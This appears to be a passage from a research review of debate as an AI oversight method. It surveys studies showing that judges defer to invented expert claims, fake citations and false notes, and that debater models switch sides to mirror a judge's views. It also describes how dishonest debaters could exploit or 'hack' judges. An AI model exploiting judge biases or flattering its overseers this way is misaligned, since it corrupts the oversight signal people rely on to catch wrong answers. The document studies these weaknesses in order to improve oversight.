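The hardest case is when the judge can't check the exposure. If one debater says that most specialists agree and the other says that they don't, the judge has two unsupported claims. The judge also has to trust the speaker to believe an accusation of lying, and a dishonest debater can make a false one. Suppose the honest side cites a real consensus, and the dishonest side persuades the judge that the consensus is fake and also uses a false cue of its own. With the same numbers, the honest side's chance of winning falls to s(1 − 0.5 − 1.5), or 27%.

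Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was easily swayed by the critic. Letting the proposer reply raised validation accuracy nearly to the level achieved with the standard judge and no reply. In the code and logic debates of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, however, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later replies made almost no difference. Those debates did not involve training, so replies might still matter once debaters have learned to exploit the judge.

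The debaters could also hold a second debate about whether someone argued unfairly in the first. Kovařík and Carey mention this option but warn that the second debate may be even harder to judge than the original question.

### What debate theory assumes about the judge

In the small model, the judge has a fixed weakness. The basic version of feature debate has a much better judge, who starts with accurate beliefs and updates them correctly on each revealed feature. The judge's only simplification is to ignore that the debaters may have chosen their evidence strategically.

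Kovařík and Carey also study a version in which each statement is an independent piece of evidence. The judge adds up the evidence in log-odds:

final belief = starting belief + evidence for − evidence against

In feature debate, each piece of evidence gets the weight it deserves. The small model has the same additive form, but its judge also adds a bonus for the cue.

The debaters' rewards depend on how close their answers are to the judge's final belief, which may differ from the truth. When the evidence is independent, each debater does best by predicting that belief and giving it as their answer. If the judge starts with accurate beliefs and hears all the important evidence, this answer will be close to the truth.

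Kovařík and Carey suggest representing a biased judge as one with the wrong starting belief. Suppose the judge should start at 50% and the evidence should raise that to 73%. A biased judge who starts at 12% will reach only 27% on the same evidence, so both debaters do best by answering 27%. This mirroring comes from optimal play by debaters who say nothing false about the evidence.

Kovařík and Carey warn that the failures in their worst-case examples might become normal if the judge is biased. They also suggest that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, just as it might exploit one in the debate software. Bribes and threats could work even if the debater couldn't follow through on them, because the judge only has to believe them. An invented consensus could work for the same reason.

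Newer protocols offer stronger guarantees for honest debaters. Li and colleagues prove that, under their rules, an honest Alice can always win if her original claim is correct, whatever Bob does. If the claim is incorrect, an honest Bob can win with overwhelming probability. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that Bob had some winning reply to each dishonest strategy, and finding that reply could be complicated. The new rules give Bob an efficient way to find a flawed part of Alice's argument and show it to the human judge. But this doesn't help Bob if the judge accepts the flawed part because Alice says that experts do.

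Buhl and colleagues state their assumptions about the judge explicitly. They imagine an extremely expensive procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge to rule on each line of debate. An actual debate follows only one line but aims to reach the same answer. If people systematically misjudge a certain kind of claim, the full procedure can get the answer wrong, and a debate that perfectly reproduces that answer will also be wrong. The safety argument therefore needs limits on how far human judgments systematically depart from reality and how far the simulated judge systematically departs from human judgments.

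In the small model, random errors do less harm than deference. If neither side uses a cue and the judge reverses one verdict in five at random, the honest side's win rate falls from 73% to 64%. The correct answer still wins more often, so training still favours it. When the judge defers to a cue that only the dishonest side uses, the honest side wins 38% of the time. Training then favours the wrong answer, and collecting more verdicts only makes that incentive clearer.

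Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to measure systematic error. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. There, researchers can test for known biases but may miss others. It is also unclear how low the error rate needs to be. The proposal covers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, partly because Buhl and colleagues expect people to have fewer systematic biases on such questions. They still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

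Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that only experiments can resolve the uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias. They define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". A debate verdict may record a choice that hasn't been corrected in this way. If a judge picks an answer because experts seem to support it, the debater gets the reward even if the judge would change the verdict on learning that they don't. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also call for research on human supervision, and they include biased judgment and limited expertise among its main bottlenecks.

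Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) apply this concern to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. A recursive debate breaks a question into smaller ones, so the debaters influence which claims reach the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests diverse juries as a possible remedy. It also argues that judges need to be reliable on the worst claims debaters can steer them towards, not just on average.

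Suppose the dishonest side always uses a cue, but the judge defers to it on only one question in ten. If an experimenter picks the questions at random, the honest side wins about 70% of the time, close to the 73% it would win with no deference at all. But a debater who can steer every dispute towards the questions where the judge defers can reduce the honest side's win rate to 38%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't look for the judge's weak points.

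## How far judges defer to claimed authority and consensus

Experimenters can test the first premise, that deference cues move verdicts too far, without training debaters. They take an answer or a debate, add a claim that an expert or a majority supports one side, and see whether the verdict changes. Most of these experiments use model judges, because a model can judge thousands of cases cheaply and doesn't remember earlier versions of a case.

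### Majority claims and invented citations

Ye and colleagues (2024) catalogued biases in model judges and found that even strong judges showed several of them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) repeated many of their tests on newer judges. Each judge saw a question and two answers, one of them known to be better. For the majority test, the instructions included a claim that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer. For the authority test, one answer came with an invented book reference, web address or quotation.

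Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see an identical prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted those changes from the ones they observed after adding a claim to the prompt. For example, if a judge repeats 95 of 100 verdicts on an identical prompt but only 85 when the prompt also contains a majority claim, they attribute 10 changes in 100 to the claim. They called a judge biased only if they were confident that the true figure was above 5 in 100.

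None of the five language models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) met that standard for majority claims. But invented citations still changed their verdicts, and the effect was no weaker than in the 2024 judges.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Five showed a majority bias. Most decision models are language models that developers have retrained, and the conversion seems to increase the bias. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance after a majority claim, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. Decision models could be tempting as judges in debate training, which needs many verdicts, because an ordinary 2026 model judge costs about 37 times as much.

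A decision model's probability could also serve directly as a reward. In the majority and authority tests, the median decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts. Counting only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but reinforcement learning on the probability would still reward them.

Cues mostly changed low-confidence verdicts. Across most of the bias tests, decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This fits the small model of one cue, in which deference does the most damage when the two sides are nearly equal on the merits. The exception was citations attached to the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

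Those citations unexpectedly made decision models rate an answer lower. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The models' suspicion may be reasonable, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. But if judges treat real references the same way, an honest debater will lose support by citing a source. An experimenter who put fake citations only on wrong answers would also mistake this suspicion for good judgment.

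### Claims inside the answer

In a debate, claims of expert or popular support come from a debater with an obvious interest in making them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to this situation in *Can You Trick the Grader?* by putting such claims inside the answers. They asked 14 model judges to score wrong solutions to mathematics problems on a scale from 0 to 5. Some solutions included a line such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly", and others said that about 93% of people agreed with the solution.

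The effects were mostly small. In the detailed results for four judges on six problem sets, the expert claim raised the average score in 18 of 24 cases, by about 2.5% in those cases. The majority claim raised it in 11 of 24, by about 1.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded most to the expert claim, which raised its average score by 3.3% to 6.2%. GPT-4o's average score fell on five of the six problem sets with the expert claim and on all six with the majority claim, which lowered it by 2.6% to 6.5%. A debater training against a judge like GPT-4o would learn to leave out the majority claim.

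Debaters can also combine claims. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, neither claim alone raised the average score on any problem set by more than 2.2%, but the two together raised it by 4.4% to 9.5%. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions, either claim increased a solution's win rate from 36% to 41%, mostly by turning ties into wins. This comparison used only 100 problems, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

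Hwang and colleagues then warned this judge to ignore persuasion. The warning weakened some of the seven techniques they studied, but much of the overall effect remained. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the effect, because the judge included the persuasive language in its justification.

### Expert labels

In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions that asked for simple explanations, with one answer labeled "Expert" and the other "Unknown". Swapping the labels, while keeping the answers the same, changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. Swapping "Human" and "Unknown" labels changed it by 7 points.

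The judge's written explanations never mentioned the labels, so a developer reading them would find no sign of the bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same ranking of sources, with experts first, then unspecified humans, language models and unknown sources. The judges in that study also rarely acknowledged the labels.

In the cue-swap test, the expert label's effect is half the difference between the two versions, or about 9 points here. In an otherwise even contest, this effect implies a deference strength d of about 0.36 in the small model, far below the 1.5 in the earlier example. If the honest side leads by 1 on the merits and only the dishonest side uses a cue of this strength, the honest side's chance of winning falls from 73% to 65%. The correct answer still usually wins, but training would reward the cue because it raises the dishonest side's chance of winning by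 about 8 points.

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested four levels of claimed expertise on scientific, legal and medical questions and found that models defer more to sources with more claimed expertise, even on tasks with fixed answers. These models were answering questions, not judging debates, but a judge with the same tendency would give debaters a reason to exaggerate their sources' expertise, since an impressive credential is as easy to invent as a modest one.

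The effect of a cue also depends on the type of question. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested planted cues on a small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score without any cue was 5.84. Authority cues had their largest effects on knowledge questions, lowering the average by 1.25 points on a set of biomedical questions and by 0.98 on a broad test of academic knowledge. This makes sense, because a judge that lacks a fact has to rely on another source. Majority cues had their largest effects on reasoning questions, which is harder to explain, since a judge can often check the reasoning from the text alone.

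### When the judge can inspect the evidence

All of these judges had to decide from text alone. Brown and colleagues gave their judges tools to run code, query databases and read files before deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. If judges defer only because they can't check a claim, tools should stop them from deferring.

In one case, the agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge queried the database, found all 200 records and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. Brown and colleagues then repeated the test with a false note that a domain expert had verified that the agent failed. The judge again found all 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. But it added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the run with a confidence of 0.70.

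Across five sets of tasks, false expert notes overturned 11% of correct verdicts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% by Qwen3-235B, 28% by GPT-OSS-120B and 38% by Claude Opus 4.7. Without a note, Opus was the most accurate of the four, at 76%. Its accuracy fell to 47%, the lowest of the four, when a false note opposed every correct verdict.

The database case was typical of the two Claude judges. In about 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge reached the correct conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. The two smaller judges more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to agree. Extra checking did not protect the Claude judges, which were more likely to give in on runs where they took more steps. (Harder cases may take more steps, so the checking itself may not be to blame.)

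This strongly suggests that the judge deferred too much, because it had already seen the evidence for itself. A judge that has counted 200 records might reasonably wonder whether the expert knows of some other requirement, but it should look for that requirement and fail the run only if it finds one.

When Sonnet's original verdict was wrong, a note pointing towards the truth led it to correct itself about 30% of the time. Across all four judges, only a third of such corrections came from a useful new check. In the rest, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had or accepted the note's claim without checking it.

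Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet which types of error a failed run contained, and added a note claiming that the run contained every type on a list. When they attributed the note to a domain expert, Sonnet marked 80% of the error types it had previously left unmarked. It marked 62% when the note gave no source and 38% when they attributed the note to another model judge. Much of the effect therefore came from the bare assertion, and attributing it to an expert increased the effect. When they attributed the note to an automated checker, Sonnet marked 62% if the note used the word "definitely" and 22% if it used "possibly".

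These notes were usually in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, so a judge has better reason to trust them than a debater's claim. When Brown and colleagues moved their strongest note from the system prompt to a turn at the end of the agent's transcript, its effect fell from 77% to 43%. When they scattered it across 25 turns, the effect was 42%. A debater's claim would also appear in a transcript, so 43% is more relevant to debate than 77%, although the experiment had no opponent to contradict the note.

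False notes were better at discrediting good work than at defending bad work on four of the five sets of tasks. On the database tasks, for example, they overturned 61% of correct passes and 34% of correct fails. If judges behave the same way in debates, a critic who claims that experts reject a solution will have an advantage over a proposer who claims that they accept it.

### Checking a critic or taking its word

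A critic can benefit from deference without mentioning any experts if the judge accepts an objection just because the critic made it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for changing a grid. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution.

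The judges were scored with macro-F1, which is the average of their F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines how many of them the judge recognises with how often it is right when it calls a solution correct. Because macro-F1 averages the two scores, a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked something out for themselves.

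| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

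The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have approved. Debate made no clear difference in the last two pairings. The judges in those pairings did less of their own checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were witness testimony.

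Deference may not be the whole explanation. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so even a careful judge could have learned little from it. Five pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

On code, the judge that benefited from debate was also the most capable. It solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 59% and 52% for the other two. An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes a minimum capability that judges need for checking, which varies by subject. Judges below this threshold make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try to check. The gpt-oss judge, which did not improve significantly with debate on code, improved on mathematics from 0.682 under consultancy to 0.746 with debate.

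But that judge scored 0.750 on mathematics when it saw only the solution. Its score fell when the proposer argued for the solution and returned to about where it started when the critic was added, so debate had mostly offset the harmful effect of one-sided persuasion. Qwen3-4B also did best on mathematics when it saw only the solution.

Even judges above the threshold may lean heavily on the critic. On one measure of how many cases it identified correctly, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder questions, which probably explains part of the drop. Still, the updated account concludes that the judges were likely "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to solve the problems themselves. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts and so exclude cases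 where a judge followed a mistaken critic.

The critics in these experiments also had no reason to mislead the judge, since they could agree with a good solution. But in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution. A judge who adopts the critic's view might do well with an honest critic but badly with one that has learned to object to everything.

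More capable judges are therefore not always safer. Hwang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave in to persuasion more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o more often than the smaller GPT-4o mini. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the judge that was most accurate without a note also lost the most accuracy when given a false note. Capability helps a judge find the right answer, but that is of little use if the judge abandons the answer when an expert disagrees.

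### Human judges

The closest debate evidence on human judges comes from the detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Two models argued over which of two suspects was guilty, and the judge had not read the story. The researchers wrote 68 debates about four stories. Four were ordinary debates, and in the other 64 one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (giving undue weight to early information). The 369 participants judged one debate each and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

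The pooled shift towards the manipulated side was 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Of the four tactics, jargon is the closest to a claim of authority. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 17.8, so jargon alone may have had no effect. The debaters had to stick to the facts of the story, so they could not invent an expert or a consensus.

Recognising the tactic may have helped. Only 88 participants (about 30%) correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, participants said which side they thought was manipulated after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

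Participants who focused on physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that arguments on the merits can help judges reach the right answer, although these participants may have just been better at solving mysteries.

Two features of the design could make the 8.6-point effect larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out that the jargon was empty. They also used only manipulated debates that had already swayed a model judge. But these tactics came from a prompt, and training might produce more effective ones.

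People may defer even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people with a chatbot's help answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. This weakens the experiment's apparent evidence that people could supervise a model that knew more than they did.

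Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. For example, someone who knows 40% of the answers and follows a chatbot that answers 70% of the other questions correctly will score 82% without catching any of the chatbot's mistakes. This strategy stops working as models improve, because the person adds nothing to the chatbot's accuracy once it knows everything they know.

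In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% when GPT-4 also suggested what to look into, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

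On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took the lack of any contradiction as confirmation. One participant, unable to resolve a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

An opponent might have pointed out the contradiction that these participants failed to find. Recchia and colleagues tried a minimal version of this in a preliminary experiment with 192 other people and an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could question it were right 69%. People who also read one argument for each answer reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. Neither argument included a rebuttal of the other, so the experiment did not test whether rebuttals help.

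None of these experiments put a claim of expert support in front of people judging a debate, so its effect on them is unknown.

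## Debaters who side with the judge's views

A debater can mirror a judge with only an idea of what the judge already thinks. A debater who picks a side this way on a factual question ignores the truth. It is less obvious which kinds of agreement are a problem on a question of value, such as whether to break a promise, because the judge's outlook may be part of what makes an answer right for that judge.

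### Arguing from values and echoing opinions

Irving and Askell propose that human values are roughly the choices people would make after reflection. If so, a debate on a moral question should help judges work out what they would choose on reflection, and a debater can hardly do that without appealing to what the judge cares about.

One dilemma in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is whether a high-school teacher who sees a student cheating in an exam should ignore it. The student has had a hard time and needs to pass to move up a year.

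In a debate about whether a teacher should look away, the judge might care most about helping people in difficulty and lean towards yes. A debater could echo that opinion by saying, "You're right that compassion comes first here, so the teacher should look away." This teaches the judge nothing and gives the opponent no argument to answer.

A debater could instead start from the judge's concern for the student and give reasons for the same answer: "A report would mean repeating the year, and the student's troubles will probably be over by the summer. A private warning teaches the same lesson with less harm." The opponent can argue from the same concern for the opposite answer: "A pass won't help a student who can't follow next year's lessons. The teacher should stop the cheating and ask the school for a resit." Both arguments depend on claims the other side can dispute, such as whether the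 school allows resits. If it does, the judge may change the verdict without changing values.

An experimenter can distinguish mirroring from arguing from the judge's values by changing the judge's opinion while keeping those values fixed. A debater who argues from the values then has no reason to switch sides. The results are harder to interpret if the values change, because a debater who recommends mercy to a merciful judge and punishment to a strict one might be flattering both, or might be correctly working out what each would endorse.

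This defence hardly applies to some contentious questions. For example, Carro and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The answer depends largely on what will happen, which a judge's temperament doesn't affect.

### Exploitation without a right answer

When a question has a known answer, an experimenter can check whether a cue sways the judge more than it should. A moral dilemma has no such answer, but the experimenter can use two other standards.

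One standard is whether the debater's agreement is independent of the judge's views. An experimenter can check this, even when the moral question under debate isn't a factual one, by asking the model for its view before telling it anything about the judge. The more often the debater sides with judges whose view it doesn't share, the less its agreement should count.

The other standard is reflection. A debater exploits the judge if it wins a verdict the judge would withdraw after hearing the best case for the other side, or after learning that the same debater would have argued the opposite to someone else. This standard is closer to the purpose of debate, but measuring it takes a lot of work because the experimenter has to bring the judge back and supply the missing arguments.

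The first standard assumes that a model has a view of its own. However, *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that, on questions where people disagree, models were fairly neutral when they answered directly but much more likely to take a stance when they judged or debated. A model that seems to abandon its view to please a judge may therefore never have held a firm one.

### Choosing a side for a particular judge

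Carro and colleagues kept only questions on which models gave stable answers. They began with 300 questions: 50 causal and moral scenarios from cognitive science papers, 200 other moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions of opinion. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times. They had to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words, and each model's most common answer counted as its view. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded any that a model then answered inconsistently, leaving 145.

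The models' views on these questions formed clear patterns. For example, the models chose obeying the law over keeping a promise whenever the two conflicted. Their later changes of side are therefore unlikely to be random, although forcing them to take a stance may have made them look more committed than they were.

For each question, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one case, the model had put doing one's duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and win, and asked which side it wanted to defend. In a comparison condition, they gave the model the same goal but no description of the judge.

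Models frequently gave up their own view when the prompt described a judge who would disagree with it, and rarely did so when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The instruction to win can't explain this difference by itself, because the prompt included it with or without a description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate, so expecting an opponent did not consistently discourage models from siding with the judge.

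This is direct evidence that models readily mirror a judge's views, even without training on debate verdicts. Whether such training would strengthen the habit depends on whether mirroring wins debates. The experiment could not test this because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the descriptions and was instructed to be objective. A debater that chose the vigilante side for a judge described as vindictive therefore argued before a judge with no such leaning. Carro and colleagues leave open how the choice of side affects win rates, and they could not measure the judge's accuracy because the questions had no right answers.

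The descriptions of the judges also mixed values with opinions. A vindictive judge might endorse the vigilante answer on reflection, in which case the model correctly inferred it from that judge's values. To isolate echoing, the descriptions would need to give two judges the same values but opposite opinions.

### The advantage of arguing for one's own view

In the debates that followed, and also in consultancy, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It also suggests that a debater who switches sides to please the judge may argue less convincingly.

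However, the arguments that models made against their own views don't seem to have been worse. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but they doubt the comparison holds.

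A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters. Haiku usually picked the same side of a question each time it judged it, whichever models were debating. It did so in about 86% of sequential debates, 85% of simultaneous ones and 78% of consultancies. Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's existing beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. The debaters and the judge are all language models with broadly similar training, so they probably agree that, for example, a personal trainer shouldn't invent certifications. If so, a debater that defended its own view was usually defending the judge's view too.

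If so, the experiment contains indirect evidence that taking the judge's side helps debaters win. A debater who knew which side Haiku usually picked, and always took it, would have won about 85% of the debates. The strongest debater, o3, won a little over 70% when it had to argue both sides. Some sides may be easier to defend, so bias may not explain all of Haiku's consistency. But on these questions, choosing the side Haiku usually picked seems to have mattered at least as much as arguing well.

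### Whether mirroring would win with human judges

A better test needs questions with known answers and judges whose opinions the experimenter has recorded. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Each judge gave a first answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The models had reference sources to cite, and the judges could question the models.

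Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped judges of both general outlooks, with mainstream and sceptical judges each gaining about 7 points. In consultancy, mainstream judges lost about 7 points and sceptics gained 5.

Even so, only 24% of mainstream judges and 28% of sceptics changed their first answer after a debate, so the debater defending that answer won about three times in four. Much of this advantage came from judges who had been right from the start, and a truthful debater would have taken the same side in those debates. Siding with the judge means arguing for a wrong answer only when the judge starts out wrong.

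Rahman and colleagues' percentages imply that about 55% of the judges who started out wrong were still wrong after the debate. A debater who sided with the judges who started out wrong would have won slightly more often than one who told them the truth. More generally, if debate corrects fewer than half of the judges who start out wrong, a debater who knows both the truth and the judge's first answer will win more often by siding with that answer than by arguing for the truth.

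Debate corrected judges' wrong first answers less often when the judges were more confident in them. It corrected 62% of those held with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. The groups are fairly small, but the results suggest that a debater would gain most by mirroring the views of judges who are most confident in their wrong answers.

In consultancy, the model won 86% of sessions when it argued for the judge's first answer and 60% when it argued against it. But when the judge started out wrong, arguing for the correct answer worked almost as well as agreeing with the judge, with win rates of 75% and 81%. Judges gave up wrong answers more readily when no opponent was defending those answers. In a debate, the opponent protects judges from a misleading model but can also give them reasons to keep a wrong answer.

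The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues found a larger gain in accuracy from debate and a stronger incentive for debaters to mirror the judge's views. Its obscure topics included mirror molecules and exascale computers. Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, the number with the right answer rose from 38 to 53. Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

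Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 35 kept it, so a debater who sided with them would have beaten one arguing for the truth 65% of the time.

The table estimates how often two kinds of debater would have won in each experiment, if changing sides had no other effect.

| Experiment | Always takes the judge's first answer | Always takes the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 86% | 84% |
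| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), debate | 75% | 58% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The last row shows that debate can make judges more accurate while rewarding debaters for agreeing with them. Both can happen because accuracy depends on how many judges change their minds in the right direction, while the best side for a debater to take depends on which side most judges end up choosing.

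The estimates come from debates in which the experimenters assigned the sides, so they could be too high or too low. People may make more mistakes on claims whose false version is easy to defend, which would exaggerate the benefit of mirroring the judge's views. But a debater who knew the judge's opinion could adapt its wording as well as its side, and models are especially persuasive when they tailor arguments to an individual.

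The debater also has to know what the judge thinks about the specific question, and a general description may not reveal that. In the 2026 human experiments, people's general belief about a topic matched their first answer to the specific question only 67% of the time. For example, someone who doubts that supersonic aircraft have ever flown reliably might still answer correctly about American aviation policy in the 1970s.

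A debater who guessed the judge's first answer from the judge's general belief, and argued for it, would win about 59% of debates (0.67 × 75% + 0.33 × 25%), almost exactly as many as a debater who always told the truth. Rough knowledge of a judge therefore gives a debater who knows the right answer little reason to mirror the judge, although it could still help one who doesn't. Hiding the judge's views or assigning the sides would further reduce the opportunity to mirror.

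### Model judges with views of their own

Model judges gained less from debate than people did. Among model judges without an assigned belief in the 2026 study, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 93% to 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 91%, and GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 85%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, about the same as guessing. The stronger models probably had little to gain because they already knew most of the facts, but that doesn't explain why the weakest ones got worse.

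Carro and colleagues then gave model judges a general belief in the system prompt, sometimes true and sometimes false. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Those with a true belief went from 91% to 93%. In both cases, the side that matched the judge's assigned belief won more than 90% of the debates, so a debater who knew that belief could have won most debates just by choosing the matching side.

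Other models were less predictable. With a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. The system prompt also asked judges to answer authentically from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues warn that judges may have found these instructions contradictory, so some of the apparent stubbornness may be role-play.

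Rahman and colleagues' results support that caution, since they show that an assigned outlook doesn't always make a model ignore evidence. Their model judges also received human-like descriptions, including beliefs about COVID-19, but reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for model judges without a description. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

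Beliefs that a model acquires in ordinary training are more relevant to debate training than assigned beliefs, because a judge can hold them without a developer assigning them. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were, using a collection of 27,756 arguments on subjective, harmful and false claims. A bare assertion that fitted the judge's trained beliefs scored higher than a well-crafted argument against them, even when the researchers told the judge to assess only the rhetoric. With such a judge, a debater could gain more by choosing the side the judge favours than by arguing well.

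A debater that faces the same model judge throughout training could learn to side with its views without being given a description of the judge. The judge would have the same leanings in every debate, and the debater could learn them from its wins and losses. Testing this debater with different judge descriptions might not reveal the problem, because it would take the same side each time and its transcripts would look like those of a model with settled opinions.

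### Panels of judges

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries, which might make mirroring harder because a debater can't agree with everyone on a divided panel. The effect depends largely on how the judges' views are distributed. If each judge independently has a 50% chance of holding a false belief, a debater who knows only these odds can't predict the majority's view better than chance. But if the judges share a bias, a larger panel is easier to predict. When each judge's chance of holding the false belief is 60%, the majority holds it 65% of the time on a three-judge panel and 71% of the time on a seven-judge panel.

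Carro and colleagues grouped participants who had read the same debate into panels of three and counted their votes. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant and slightly larger than the gain for single judges. But when most of a panel held the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, up from 19.4%, so most of these panels would still have rewarded the debater who took their side.

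Letting people discuss the debate did not measurably improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four, participants' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after they discussed it. When one person deliberated with two language models, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant.

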